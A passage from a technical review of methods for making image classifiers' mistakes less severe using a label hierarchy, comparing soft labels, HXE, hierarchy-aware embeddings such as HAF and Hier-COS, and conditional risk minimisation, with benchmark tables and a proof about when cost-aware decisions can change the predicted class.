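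In this tree Z is the same for every class, so the most probable class under r is also the class with the lowest expected penalty under q, if the penalty for a mistake is 1 − exp(−βd). For small β this penalty is close to βd, which is proportional to LCA height. Ideal soft-label training with a small β therefore gives the same answers as conditional risk minimisation (CRM) applied to an ideal cross-entropy model. With a large β all mistakes have nearly the same penalty, so the answer is the most probable class under q. Soft labels can therefore match either decision rule or fall between them, depending on β, but changing β means retraining the network.

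A practical difficulty with soft labels is that the network has to learn tiny differences between nearly equal probabilities. In the table, the output for "bus" exceeds the output for "rose" by only 0.002 at β = 1, and all four outputs approach 0.25 as β approaches 0. A post-hoc rule can instead compare expected costs of 1.10 and 1.15.

With hundreds of classes, the targets are flat even at much larger values of β. No distance exceeds 1, so every wrong class gets at least e^(−β) times the true class's share. With the 608 classes of tieredImageNet-H and β = 5, the true class gets at most 20% of the target. The model from Garg and colleagues with a 75% error on iNaturalist-19 used β = 4, which gives the true species at most 5% and each other species in the same lowest group more than half the true species's share.

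In most real trees Z also differs between classes, so the equivalence with a cost-sensitive decision is only approximate. A species with 13 siblings has a much larger Z than one with no close relatives. The ideal output divides each class's true probability by its Z before spreading it, which treats species from large groups as rarer than they are.

The outputs of a soft-label network no longer estimate the posterior, whatever the tree. At β = 1, the ideal network assigns bus 0.27 when its true probability is 0.35, so the outputs need correcting before anyone uses them as probabilities.

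Soft labels do have an advantage for shortlists. For a picture that clearly shows a bus, the ideal output under cross-entropy or HXE is 1 for bus and 0 for everything else, which doesn't rank the other classes. The ideal soft-label output puts car second and the plants last. Training on soft labels therefore teaches the classifier to rank the wrong classes by their distance from the correct one in the tree, which is what distance@k measures.

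### The 2020 experiment

Bertinetto and colleagues compared the two losses with plain cross-entropy and three earlier methods on tieredImageNet-H and iNaturalist-19. They trained a ResNet-18 with each method for 200,000 steps on batches of 256 images. They varied α from 0.1 to 0.9 and β from 4 to 30, and used the validation images to pick one mild and one strong setting of each loss for the final test.

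| Data set and loss | Top-1 error | Mistake severity | Distance@1 | Distance@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **tieredImageNet-H** | | | | |
| Cross-entropy | 31.58% | 6.97 | 2.20 | 5.63 |
| HXE, α = 0.2 | 32.31% | 6.87 | 2.22 | 5.53 |
| HXE, α = 0.5 | 37.24% | 6.58 | 2.45 | 5.44 |
| Soft labels, β = 30 | 31.72% | 6.98 | 2.21 | 5.62 |
| Soft labels, β = 5 | 37.29% | 6.62 | 2.47 | 5.19 |
| **iNaturalist-19** | | | | |
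| Cross-entropy | 44.04% | 2.43 | 1.07 | 1.91 |
| HXE, α = 0.1 | 44.01% | 2.33 | 1.03 | 1.79 |
| HXE, α = 0.5 | 52.06% | 2.16 | 1.13 | 1.81 |
| Soft labels, β = 30 | 44.00% | 2.35 | 1.03 | 1.58 |
| Soft labels, β = 10 | 55.54% | 2.10 | 1.16 | 1.48 |

The mild settings on iNaturalist-19 give the best evidence for both losses. The number of mistakes is practically the same as for cross-entropy, and mistake severity is 3% to 4% lower, so the improvement is small but passes the test of equal accuracy. As the theory suggests, soft labels improve the shortlist much more than HXE does. They lower distance@5 from 1.91 to 1.58, while HXE lowers it to 1.79.

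The strong settings lower average severity mainly by adding milder mistakes, the problem Karthik and colleagues identified. On tieredImageNet-H, HXE with α = 0.5 makes 566 more mistakes per 10,000 pictures than the baseline, and each extra mistake adds an average of only 4.4 to the total LCA height.

On tieredImageNet-H, the mild settings bring little benefit. Soft labels with β = 30 give results indistinguishable from cross-entropy. If the nearest relative of a class is at height 5 in a tree of height 13, its share of the target is only about one hundred-thousandth of the true class's share, so training is almost the same as with ordinary labels. On iNaturalist-19, the same β leaves a species with 13 siblings about 85% of the target and gives most of the rest to the siblings. A value of β that works for one tree therefore may not suit another. HXE with α = 0.2 lowers severity on tieredImageNet-H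 by 0.10 but raises error by 0.7 points.

Bertinetto and colleagues concluded that, at any given error rate on tieredImageNet-H, HXE produced the least severe mistakes of the methods they tried, while soft labels were generally better for longer lists of predictions. They also saw an inherent tension between accuracy and milder mistakes, which they speculated might be related to the trade-off between accuracy and robustness to deliberately altered images. For HXE, though, the tension must come from limited capacity, data or training, because the loss has the same ideal outputs as cross-entropy. For soft labels, part of the tension comes from the loss itself, because the ideal network sometimes ranks a less probable class first.

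Their confidence intervals come from five neighbouring points in each model's training, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if training were repeated. The variation between Garg and colleagues' later runs suggests that a severity difference of 0.10 on iNaturalist-19 is still unlikely to be due to chance. A bigger worry is that neither loss matched the stronger baseline in those runs.

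### Other hierarchical losses

A more direct approach is to train on the tree distance. Wu, Tygert and LeCun, in *A hierarchical loss and its problems when classifying non-hierarchically*, wanted a measure for recommending places, where suggesting a Vietnamese restaurant to someone who asked for a Thai one is better than suggesting a park. Their score, the "win", adds up the probabilities of the groups on the path to the true class, halving the weight at each step down. They trained text classifiers on it and found that training with ordinary cross-entropy often improved the win nearly as much. They attribute this to the optimisation, which can get stuck when it starts from random weights.

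Another drawback of the formula is that the win is linear in the probabilities, so the ideal network puts all its probability on the class with the highest expected win. In the running example, after rescaling the win to run from 0 to 1, bus has an expected win of 0.45 and rose 0.425, so the ideal output would be 100% bus. That is the cost-sensitive answer, but it loses all information about the network's uncertainty. The same holds for losses based on the Wasserstein distance, which *Label tree semantic losses for rich multi-class medical image segmentation* (2025) lists among the main alternatives. This distance measures how far the predicted probabilities must move through the tree to reach the right class. Urbani and colleagues show that with a single true class it equals the expected tree distance, which is also linear in the probabilities.

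*When Labels Have Structure* (Chan, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano, 2026) gives the network an output for every node of the tree and adds the probabilities upwards, so that each group's probability includes those of its members. It also spreads the target from the true class to the groups above it, with a setting d for the share that stays at each step. The paper trains six kinds of network from scratch on three datasets. Its loss gave higher accuracy than cross-entropy in 15 of the 18 combinations, and the average gain over all 18 was 4.66 points. The comparison favours the new loss a little, because the paper reports the best of six runs for it and the best of four for cross-entropy.

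They also trained a single layer on the fixed features of DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model. On CIFAR-100, their loss reached an accuracy of 96.9%, cross-entropy 96.6% and HXE at most 92.7%. On NABirds, a collection of bird photographs, HXE with α = 0.5 reached only 64.9%, against 83.5% for cross-entropy. But their version of the CIFAR-100 tree has only two levels below the root, and in such a tree the new loss with d = 0.5 and no further smoothing has the same formula as HXE with α = 0.41, up to a constant factor. The gap on CIFAR-100 is therefore probably due more to the extra outputs or the details of training than to the loss formulas. The comparison also doesn't show whether the mistakes became milder. The network trained with the new loss picked the right aircraft family more often, but it was also nearly 11 points more accurate on the individual aircraft types.

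*H²EDL* (2026) multiplies factors for all the groups above a class, so a class in an implausible group is penalized at every level. On a set of aircraft photographs, its accuracy was indistinguishable from that of ordinary cross-entropy, but 46.2% of its mistakes still had the right manufacturer, compared with 38.9% for cross-entropy.

HXE has also been used outside the benchmarks. *ORACLE* (2025), a classifier for flaring and exploding objects in the night sky, and *Leveraging Multimodality for Real-Time Classification of Transients and Variables* (2026) both use a version with additional weights for rare classes. With those weights, siblings no longer count equally, so HXE's ideal output is no longer the true posterior and shifts towards the rare classes. *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery* (2026) lowers α from 1.5 to 0.3 over 30 passes through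 the data. Each level counts 22% as much as the one above it at the start and 74% at the end, so training concentrates on broad groups first and gives finer ones more weight later. *Deep Hierarchical Knowledge Loss for Fault Intensity Diagnosis* (2026) also sets its weights by height in the tree, but it treats every node as a separate yes-or-no question and adds constraints that keep the answers consistent.

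*Hierarchy-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a method similar to soft labels. At every level of the tree, it moves a small part of the target probability from the correct class to classes with the same parent.

Several recent medical losses replace the tree with a table of how severe each kind of mistake is. *Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications* (2026) adds a penalty for each wrong class that grows with the probability the network gives that class and with the severity of the mistake, such as confusing two of the five grades of diabetic eye disease. *Risk-Calibrated Learning* (2026) scales the training signal by the severity of the network's current mistake, so calling a malignant tumour benign counts for more than confusing two benign tumours.

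When the weights depend on the network's current prediction, the loss tends to hold ambiguous pictures near the boundary between two classes. Suppose that mistakes across groups get a weight of 2 in the running example and everything else gets a weight of 1. While the network predicts "rose" for these pictures, the ones that show vehicles count double and push the prediction towards "bus". Once it predicts "bus", the ones that show plants count double and push it back.

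*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) tested a range of cost-sensitive training methods on five datasets, with a separate cost for each picture, and none consistently beat standard cross-entropy. On iNaturalist pictures, weighting examples by cost raised the average cost from 10.39% to 11.08% when the pretrained features were kept fixed, but lowered it from 9.34% to 8.77% when the whole network was trained. The paper suggests that full training lets the network learn features that predict the cost, which are missing from the pretrained network.

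## Changing the features: hierarchy-aware embeddings and multi-level classifiers

HXE and soft labels act on the network's output probabilities. Other training-time methods act one step earlier, on the feature vector h. The last layer stores a weight vector w for each class, and the class's score is the dot product of w and h, usually plus a constant. The score is high when h points in nearly the same direction as w.

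If the weight vectors for bus and car point in similar directions, features that score well for one also score fairly well for the other. When a blurred photograph of a bus produces features that miss the bus direction, the nearest alternative is car, which is a mild mistake. But the closer the two directions are, the smaller the error in h needed to turn a correct "bus" into "car", so every method of this kind has to bring related classes together without making them hard to tell apart.

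### Fixed targets: word vectors and points on a sphere

DeViSE (Frome et al., 2013) takes its target directions from text. A language model trained on Wikipedia gives each word a vector, and words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The image network then learns to produce a vector with a high cosine similarity to the correct label's vector, meaning that the two point in nearly the same direction. DeViSE needs no tree, but it does need a word vector for every class. Barz and Denzler (2018), in *Hierarchy-based Image Embeddings for Semantic Image Retrieval*, could not automatically match about a third of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to word vectors, and the vocabulary lacked the scientific bird names in NABirds. Training also takes longer because the image network first has to learn ordinary classification.

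Barz and Denzler compute the targets from the tree instead. They define the similarity of two classes as 1 minus their LCA height divided by the height of the tree. Each class becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1, and the dot product of any two points equals the similarity of the classes. The algorithm places the classes one at a time. The first goes at (1, 0, 0, ...). Each later class must have the right dot product with all the earlier ones, which gives a set of linear equations with a single solution, and one extra coordinate then brings its length to 1. In the running example, siblings have a similarity of 0.5 and classes from different groups have 0, so the points are:

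- rose: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- sunflower: (0.5, 0.87, 0, 0)
- bus: (0, 0, 1, 0)
- car: (0, 0, 0.5, 0.87)

The target vectors of sibling classes are 60° apart, and those of a plant and a vehicle are 90° apart. The network's output v has length 1, as the targets do. Training minimises 1 − v · t, where t is the target of the true class, and the classifier predicts the class whose target is nearest to v.

For pictures that look the same to the network and have the true posterior q, the average loss is lowest when v points in the direction of the average target, Σ q(c) t(c). The dot product of that average with the target of class k is

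Σ_c q(c) · similarity(k, c) = 1 − (expected LCA height of answering k) / (height of the tree).

The nearest target therefore belongs to the class with the lowest expected LCA height. An ideal network trained this way gives the same answer as CRM does with ideal probabilities, which is bus in the running example.

Barz and Denzler were mainly interested in image search, but they also measured classification accuracy. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with this loss alone reached 49.0% accuracy, against 73.9% for an ordinary classifier. Adding a softmax layer and a small cross-entropy term raised this to 69.2%. On NABirds without pretraining, the combined loss raised accuracy from 33.4% to 59.5%. But a competing loss that only pulls images of the same class together, without using a hierarchy, reached 56.1%, so most of that gain probably has little to do with the hierarchy.

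Crowding may explain part of the lost accuracy. In a tree with seven levels below the root, such as iNaturalist-19's, siblings have a similarity of 6/7, which puts them only 31° apart. The angle shrinks as the tree gets deeper. The method's only setting for widening it is the weight of the cross-entropy term.

Calculating the targets takes little compute, but the output needs as many dimensions as there are classes unless an approximation is good enough. The hierarchy must also be a strict tree. WordNet lists a golf cart under both "vehicle" and "golf equipment", which would make it similar to both cars and golf balls. Since cars and golf balls are not similar to each other, the distances would be inconsistent.

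### Separate outputs for each level

The conditional softmax, which has a separate softmax for each group of siblings, is one of the two ways to supply the probabilities for HXE, but it predates that loss. Bertinetto and colleagues trace the idea to language models, where Morin and Bengio used a binary tree of words to save computing time. Redmon and Farhadi applied it to images in *YOLO9000* (2016), which introduced the YOLO-v2 detector, so that they could train on several datasets whose labels differ in detail. A picture labelled only "vehicle" can train the choice between vehicles and plants without affecting the choice between bus and car. Their network reached 71.9% top-1 accuracy on the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

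Without HXE's weights, this design doesn't penalize severe mistakes more than mild ones. It changes only how the network computes the probabilities, and the loss is still ordinary cross-entropy.

Another approach puts one classifier for each level of the hierarchy on top of the same features and trains each with cross-entropy on its level's labels. Chang and colleagues found in *Your "Flamingo" is My "Bird"* (2020) that features learned for fine classes help with coarse ones, but training on coarse labels makes the features worse at separating fine classes. They therefore divide the feature vector into segments, one for each level, so that the coarse labels can't degrade the features used for the finest level.

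The segments get shorter as the tree gets deeper. If a network divides 600 features equally among the levels, each level gets 86 on iNaturalist-19, which has seven levels, and 50 on tieredImageNet-H, which has twelve. On tieredImageNet-H, 50 features would have to separate 608 classes. Liang and Davis (2023), in *Inducing Neural Collapse to a Fixed Hierarchy-Aware Frame for Reducing Mistake Severity*, retrained the method on four datasets, and their results fit this explanation. Compared with plain cross-entropy, accuracy rose by 1.8 points on FGVC-Aircraft, a set of 100 aircraft types with three levels, and by 0.3 points on CIFAR-100, which has five. It fell by 0.6 points on iNaturalist-19 and by 1.3 points on tieredImageNet-H. The datasets differ in other ways too, so depth may not be the only cause.

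Garg and colleagues trained all these methods alongside their own, Hierarchy Aware Features (HAF). They tried DeViSE only on tieredImageNet-H.

| Method | iNaturalist-19: error | Severity | Distance@1 | tieredImageNet-H: error | Severity | Distance@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 36.44% | 2.39 | 0.87 | 30.60% | 7.05 | 2.16 |
| DeViSE | – | – | – | 36.75% | 6.87 | 2.52 |
| Points on a sphere | 62.63% | 1.99 | 1.24 | 39.73% | 6.80 | 2.70 |
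| Conditional softmax | 44.37% | 2.42 | 1.08 | 33.37% | 7.02 | 2.34 |
| Divided features | 37.23% | 2.28 | 0.85 | 33.46% | 6.99 | 2.34 |
| HAF | 36.40% | 2.28 | 0.83 | 30.50% | 7.03 | 2.14 |

Barz and Denzler's method has low severity on iNaturalist-19 because it makes more mild mistakes. It makes mistakes of height 5 or more on 5.1% of all pictures, slightly above the baseline's 4.8%. DeViSE also lowers severity on tieredImageNet-H while raising distance@1. Dividing the features gives a real but small improvement on iNaturalist-19, where the total height of the mistakes falls although their number rises slightly.

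One published figure for the conditional softmax looks wrong. Garg and colleagues report a severity of 3.72 for it on CIFAR-100, against 2.35 for cross-entropy, but the accuracies they report for each level of the tree imply a severity of about 2.46. Both figures are worse than cross-entropy's, and the conditional softmax's error is also ten points higher.

### The four losses of HAF

HAF has a classifier for each level of the hierarchy, and all of them share one feature vector. It trains the coarse classifiers without cross-entropy, which avoids the problem Chang and colleagues found. Its loss is the unweighted sum of four terms, the first of which is ordinary cross-entropy on the finest classes.

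The second term, soft hierarchical consistency, compares each coarse classifier with the classifier one level below. In the running example, the fine classifier gives the two vehicles a total probability of 0.55. Suppose the group classifier gives "vehicle" 0.75. HAF measures the disagreement with the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

JS(p, r) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ r log(r/m), where m = (p + r)/2,

which is 0.022 here. It is zero when the two distributions agree and can never exceed log 2, about 0.69. Because the measure is symmetric, training moves the two classifiers towards each other, not just the coarse one towards the fine one.

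The group classifier is a single linear layer with one weight vector for all vehicles, so it can match the sums more easily when the features of buses and cars lie in the same part of the space. If it could match any set of sums exactly, this term would not affect the features.

The third term, the margin loss, takes pairs of pictures from different groups and penalises the coarse classifiers for giving them similar outputs. The penalty is max(0, M − JS), where JS is the divergence between the two outputs. Garg and colleagues set M to 3, more than four times the largest possible divergence, so the penalty never reaches zero. The term therefore pushes the groups apart throughout training, whereas a margin loss normally stops doing so once the outputs are far enough apart.

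For the fourth term, geometric consistency, HAF scales all the weight vectors to length 1 and penalises the angle between a group's vector and the sum of its members' vectors, so the "vehicle" vector should point midway between those for bus and car. This ties the group classifier to its members, so training can no longer satisfy the consistency loss by moving the group's vector alone. It doesn't by itself bring bus and car together, because if their vectors are at right angles, a vehicle vector at 45° to each already makes this term zero.

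Garg and colleagues tested the terms in different combinations:

| Losses | CIFAR-100: error | Severity | iNaturalist-19: error | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 22.11% | 2.37 | 36.48% | 2.39 |
| + consistency | 22.70% | 2.36 | 36.23% | 2.34 |
| + consistency, margin | 22.35% | 2.32 | 36.60% | 2.32 |
| + consistency, alignment | 22.12% | 2.24 | 36.34% | 2.31 |
| All four | 22.25% | 2.22 | 36.47% | 2.27 |

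On CIFAR-100, the consistency loss has almost no effect on its own, and the improvement comes when the alignment of weight vectors is added. The last step, from 2.24 to 2.22, is no larger than the variation between training runs. On iNaturalist-19, the terms contribute more evenly. No variant used alignment without consistency, so the table doesn't show whether alignment would work by itself. The error stays within about half a point of the baseline in every row, so these results are better evidence of milder mistakes than most results for earlier methods.

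The extra classifiers add little overhead, since iNaturalist-19 has only 179 groups in addition to its 1,010 species. However, every class must be at the same depth, so an uneven tree needs dummy nodes. Garg and colleagues say HAF needs no additional tuning, but later tests suggest it doesn't suit every dataset. On FGVC-Aircraft, Liang and Davis found that HAF was less accurate than cross-entropy (73.2% against 79.2%) and made more severe mistakes (2.48 against 2.12). Sani and Anand, who created HAF with Garg, later got almost the same results for it, 73.3% and 2.50.

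### Chaining the classifiers

*Bidirectional Logits Tree* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) returns to cross-entropy at every level but connects the classifiers in a chain. Only the finest classifier receives the features. Each coarser classifier receives the scores of the classifier one level below, passed through a small layer. The coarse labels can therefore affect the features only through the scores of the fine classes, which should stop the network from learning features that separate only broad groups. Coarser levels also get less weight in the loss.

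The second part of the method adjusts the tree distances. A bicycle may be as far from a motorcycle in the tree as it is from a truck, although it looks much more like the motorcycle. Lu and colleagues therefore learn a correction to the table of distances during training. They use the corrected table in the target labels and in a version of CRM that chooses the answer.

On CIFAR-100, the full method had nearly the same accuracy as cross-entropy (77.8% against 77.9%) and lower severity (2.17 against 2.35). On FGVC-Aircraft, it improved both accuracy (81.2% against 79.4%) and severity (2.00 against 2.12). The severity reduction on CIFAR-100 is larger than HAF's, but the full method combines a training method with a decision rule, so the reduction can't be attributed to the features alone. The method also has four settings to tune. The best strength for the soft part of the target labels was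 about 0.3 on both datasets, but the best setting for how sharply those labels favour near relatives was about 0.7 on one dataset and 0.3 on the other.

### Fixing the last layer in advance

Liang and Davis start from neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. Late in training, the features of all training pictures in a class shrink towards their average. Each class's average lines up with its weight vector, and the classes spread out until every pair is separated by the same angle, the widest possible. With K classes, the cosine of this angle is −1/(K − 1). With four classes, the averages point to the corners of a tetrahedron, about 109° apart, so bus is as far from rose as from car.

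Liang and Davis argue that the mistakes of such a classifier would be mostly random. In practice, networks' mistakes are far from random. In Garg and colleagues' baseline on iNaturalist-19, 59% of mistakes confuse classes in the same lowest-level group of the tree. Collapse was also incomplete in Liang and Davis's measurements, where the features and weight vectors on the two larger datasets were still aligning after 100 passes through the data. Neural collapse is better seen as a tendency that works against the hierarchy than as a description of the finished network.

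Their remedy is to choose the weight vectors before training and never change them. They call the result a hierarchy-aware frame. The cosine between two classes is

(1 − s) · exp(−γ · d) + s,

where d is the LCA height divided by the height of the tree, γ controls the spacing, and s is the lowest value, in steps of 0.02, for which vectors with these cosines exist. The exponential is the same function of distance that soft labels use, with γ in place of β. In the running example with γ = 2, siblings are 94° apart and classes from different groups are 117° apart. Barz and Denzler's points have angles of 60° and 90°, so the frame gives siblings much more room. Raising γ moves siblings further apart still.

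The network then has to learn features that fit the frame. Liang and Davis add four linear layers and use an activation function that permits negative values, because the fixed vectors can have negative coordinates and the features of most image networks can't. They combine cross-entropy with a second loss,

Σ_i (cos(w_i, h) − cos(w_i, w_y))²,

where y is the true class. The loss is zero when h points in the direction of w_y. For ambiguous pictures, it pulls the cosine for each class towards that class's average similarity to the true class, so it favours answers much like those of CRM.

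On iNaturalist-19, the frame lowered severity by 8%, from 2.22 to 2.04, while the error stayed at about 29%. Most of the reduction came from the cosine loss, since the added layers and fixed vectors without it gave 2.19. On CIFAR-100, the layers and vectors alone gave 2.37, slightly worse than the plain network's 2.34, and adding the cosine loss lowered severity to 2.21. The frame seems to help mainly as a target for the features, and less as a replacement for the last layer. It also reorders the runner-up classes, cutting distance@20 on iNaturalist-19 from 3.37 to 1.73.

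Tuning takes many training runs. Liang and Davis tried 9 combinations of γ and the loss weight on each larger dataset and 20 on each smaller one, with three runs per combination. A deeper tree doesn't require more computing resources, but more classes do, because the feature vector must have one dimension for each class, as Lu and colleagues point out. Each added layer therefore has about a million weights for the 1,010 species of iNaturalist-19, and would have 100 million for 10,000 classes.

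### An axis for every node

Hier-COS (Sani and Anand, 2025) gives each node of the tree except the root its own axis in feature space, at right angles to all the others. The running example needs six axes: plant, vehicle, rose, sunflower, bus and car. The feature vector for a picture of a bus should have large values on the vehicle and bus axes and zeros on the other four. The score of a class is the length of the feature vector when only the axes on that class's path through the tree are counted. The scores for bus and car therefore both include the value on the vehicle axis, and they differ only because of the values on the bus and car axes.

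The main loss compares a softmax over the sizes of all the feature values with a target that spreads probability along the path and puts most of it on the class itself. In the running example, the target for a bus is 38% on "vehicle" and 62% on "bus". For ambiguous pictures with that example's probabilities, the ideal output under this loss gives "bus" as the answer, because the vehicle axis receives probability from both buses and cars. A second loss pushes the remaining axes towards zero.

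How the target is divided among the levels strongly affects both severity and accuracy. When Sani and Anand gave the most weight to the coarsest level on CIFAR-100, severity fell to 1.92, but accuracy dropped to 51%. Equal weights gave 2.08 and 70%, and their chosen weights gave 2.21 and 78%. Their formula gives the class itself a smaller share as the tree gets deeper, down to 26% with seven levels.

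Sani and Anand retrained the older methods for comparison, with a ResNet-50 on every dataset except CIFAR-100:

| Dataset | Cross-entropy: error | Severity | Fixed frame: error | Severity | Hier-COS: error | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGVC-Aircraft | 20.43% | 2.09 | 19.45% | 2.00 | 18.25% | 2.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.23% | 2.33 | 22.47% | 2.24 | 22.21% | 2.21 |
| iNaturalist-19 | 29.14% | 2.23 | 28.87% | 2.05 | 28.85% | 2.06 |
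| tieredImageNet-H | 26.37% | 6.95 | 26.30% | 6.90 | 27.78% | 6.70 |

On CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist-19, Hier-COS makes milder mistakes than cross-entropy at the same or slightly lower error, but its top predictions are hardly better than those of the fixed frame. Its advantage over the frame is in how it ranks the remaining classes, which Sani and Anand measure with their own preference score. On tieredImageNet-H, its mistakes are less severe on average than those of cross-entropy, but it makes more of them and distance@1 rises from 1.83 to 1.86, so the lower severity doesn't show an overall improvement. Sani and Anand suspect that the loss handles classes at unequal depths badly.

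Hier-COS also proves that distances in this space follow the tree and that the predicted groups always form a valid path. The proofs assume that a picture's features lie exactly on the axes of one class, but real features don't. On iNaturalist-19, Hier-COS predicts the right species for 71.2% of pictures but gets every level right for only 69.9%. For the 1.3% in between, it predicts the right species but at least one wrong group. HAF has a larger gap, and in some training runs its separate classifiers contradicted one another on most pictures.

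Hier-COS scales well with depth. It uses 1,189 axes for the 1,010 species of iNaturalist-19 and doesn't need dummy nodes or a separate classifier for each level. Sani and Anand expect it to work when a class has several parents, as golf cart does in WordNet, because it relies on shared ancestors. They haven't tested this.

Retraining can also take less computation than for the other methods. Sani and Anand froze a pretrained vision transformer, a newer type of image network, and trained only the added layers, for 10 passes through the data. On iNaturalist-19, the error fell from 21.6% to 19.2%, while severity stayed practically the same (1.73 against 1.72). The shortlist improved much more, with distance@20 falling from 2.61 to 1.61. However, Hier-COS had several new layers and the baseline had only a new output layer, so the extra layers may account for some or all of the gain in accuracy.

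### Hyperbolic space

All the methods so far use flat space, where volume grows slowly with distance from the centre. In hyperbolic space, volume grows exponentially, as the number of nodes in a branching tree does with depth, so a deep tree fits into a few dimensions with little distortion. Barz and Denzler's construction already reproduces the tree similarities exactly in flat space, but it needs one dimension for each class. Hyperbolic space is therefore attractive mainly because it needs fewer dimensions, which would matter most with many thousands of classes.

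*Content-based Image Retrieval and the Semantic Gap in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes a method that embeds every node of the tree and places each class inside a cone belonging to its parent. An image network then learns to map pictures to these positions, much as in DeViSE, but the method's creators tested it only on video search. Liu and colleagues train image features to lie close to hyperbolic label positions, with the aim of recognising classes for which the network has no training pictures. Sani and Anand object that such methods need special optimisation for curved space and that nobody has shown them working on deep hierarchies of fine-grained image classes. Garg and colleagues are more hopeful and expect losses like those of HAF to carry over to hyperbolic features. Neither of these two groups tested a hyperbolic method, nor did Liang and Davis or Lu and colleagues, so their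 results can't settle the disagreement.

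## Changing the decision: picking the class with the lowest expected cost

Unlike the training-time methods, conditional risk minimisation (CRM) does not change the trained network. Anyone with a classifier and a label tree can apply it in a few lines of code. It has no settings to tune and does not need the training images.

### The rule, step by step

The rule needs a table of costs, in which C(k, j) is the cost of answering k when the true class is j. Karthik and colleagues fill the table with LCA heights. In the running example, the cost is 0 for the right class, 1 for its sibling and 2 for the two classes in the other group. The expected cost of answering k, also called its risk, is then

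R(k) = Σ_j C(k, j) · p(j),

and CRM answers with the class that has the lowest risk.

| Answer | Costs times probabilities (rose, sunflower, bus, car) | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| rose | 0 × 0.40 + 1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.35 + 2 × 0.20 | 1.15 |
| sunflower | 1 × 0.40 + 0 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.35 + 2 × 0.20 | 1.50 |
| bus | 2 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.35 + 1 × 0.20 | 1.10 |
| car | 2 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.35 + 0 × 0.20 | 1.25 |

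The answer changes from rose to bus. "Bus" is slightly more likely to be wrong than "rose", but when it is wrong, the picture often shows a car, so the mistake is mild.

When all classes sit at the same depth, the same numbers follow from the group probabilities. The LCA height of k and j is the number of nodes on k's path, below the root, that do not contain j. The risk is therefore

R(k) = Σ_v (1 − p(v)),

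where v runs over k and the groups above it, leaving out the root. So CRM picks the class with the largest total probability along its path, which is 0.35 + 0.55 = 0.90 for bus and 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85 for rose. Bus trails rose by 0.05, but vehicles lead plants by 0.10, and the larger gap decides. In an uneven tree the formula still works if each term is multiplied by the difference in height between v's parent and v.

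Computing the expected costs takes little time. For the 1,010 species of iNaturalist-19, the full table requires about a million multiplications per picture. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* reports that this takes about 0.03 milliseconds, compared with 0.02 milliseconds for picking the most probable class.

If the probabilities are right, no other rule has a lower average cost. R(k) is the average cost of answering k over all pictures that share these probabilities, so choosing the class with the lowest R(k) for every picture also gives the lowest average overall. This is a standard result of Bayesian decision theory, which Karthik and colleagues trace to a 1973 textbook by Duda and Hart. Domingos, Elkan and others developed it for unequal misclassification costs around 2000, and Deng and colleagues applied it to LCA heights in 2010. Karthik and colleagues, who claim no new algorithm, wanted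 to revive this one before others put more effort into complicated losses, because they thought the classifiers of 2010 had been too weak to show its value.

### More than half the probability settles the answer

Karthik and colleagues also proved that CRM cannot change the prediction when one class has a probability above 0.5, whatever the shape of the tree. Their proof compares the risks inside and outside the smallest group that contains two classes. A shorter proof works for any cost d that is symmetric, is zero only for the right answer, and obeys the triangle inequality, d(i, k) ≤ d(i, j) + d(j, k).

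LCA height is such a cost. The smallest group containing both i and j shares class j with the smallest group containing both j and k, so one of these groups lies inside the other. The larger group therefore contains all three classes, so the LCA height of i and k can't exceed the larger of the other two heights.

Now let i be the class with the high probability and j any other class. The difference between their risks is

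R(j) − R(i) = p(i) · d(i, j) + Σ_{k≠i} p(k) · [d(j, k) − d(i, k)].

By the triangle inequality, each square bracket is at least −d(i, j). The probabilities in the sum add up to 1 − p(i), so

R(j) − R(i) ≥ d(i, j) · (2p(i) − 1).

When p(i) is above 0.5 the right-hand side is positive, and every other class has a higher risk than i.

The limit of 0.5 can't be lowered in general. If the network assigns probabilities of 0.49 to rose, 0.48 to bus and 0.03 to car, the risk is 1.02 for rose and 1.01 for bus, so CRM switches to bus.

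Schlüter, Scharrenbach and colleagues (2005), in *Bayes risk minimization using metric loss functions*, had already proved the general result for speech recognition, where the classes are whole transcripts and the cost is the number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct one. They also found a condition that covers some cases below 0.5. For whole-number costs, no class has a lower expected cost than the most probable class i if 2p(i), plus the total probability of all classes at distance 1 except the most probable of them, is at least 1. A species with a probability of 0.42 and three siblings at distance 1, each with a probability of 0.10, meets this condition, since 0.84 + 0.20 = 1.04. *Does the cost function matter in Bayes decision rule?* derives similar conditions that a program can check in time proportional to the number of classes.

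Schlüter, Nussbaum-Thom and Ney also compared the two kinds of rule on speech data in *On the relation of Bayes Risk, Word Error, and Word Posteriors* (2010), setting the most probable transcript against the choices of two cost-aware rules. On short segments from the Wall Street Journal, the top transcript had a probability of at least 0.5 in 77% of cases. The rules disagreed on only 4% of segments, and the better cost-aware rule lowered the word error rate from 3.95% to 3.78%. On longer segments of English speeches from the European Parliament, only 16% of top transcripts reached 0.5 and the rules disagreed on 27% of segments, but the error rate fell only from 9.77% to 9.67%. A cost-aware rule can therefore choose a different transcript when the top one has a probability below 0.5, but it usually doesn't.

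### Which mistakes CRM can repair

Suppose a picture shows a bus, and the network assigns probabilities of 0.60 to rose and 0.40 to bus. Answering "rose" has a risk of 0.80 and answering "bus" a risk of 1.20, so CRM still answers "rose", which is a severe mistake. If the probabilities are right, this is the correct decision, because 60% of such pictures show roses. If the network is overconfident, the fault is in the probabilities, which CRM takes as given. Fixing a confident severe mistake requires better probabilities or different costs. The proof above assumes symmetric costs, so CRM can overturn even a confident answer when costs are asymmetric.

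Another limit is that CRM never replaces the classifier's top class with a sibling. Two classes with the same parent share every group above them, so in the path formula their risks differ only through their own probabilities, and the more probable one always has the lower risk.

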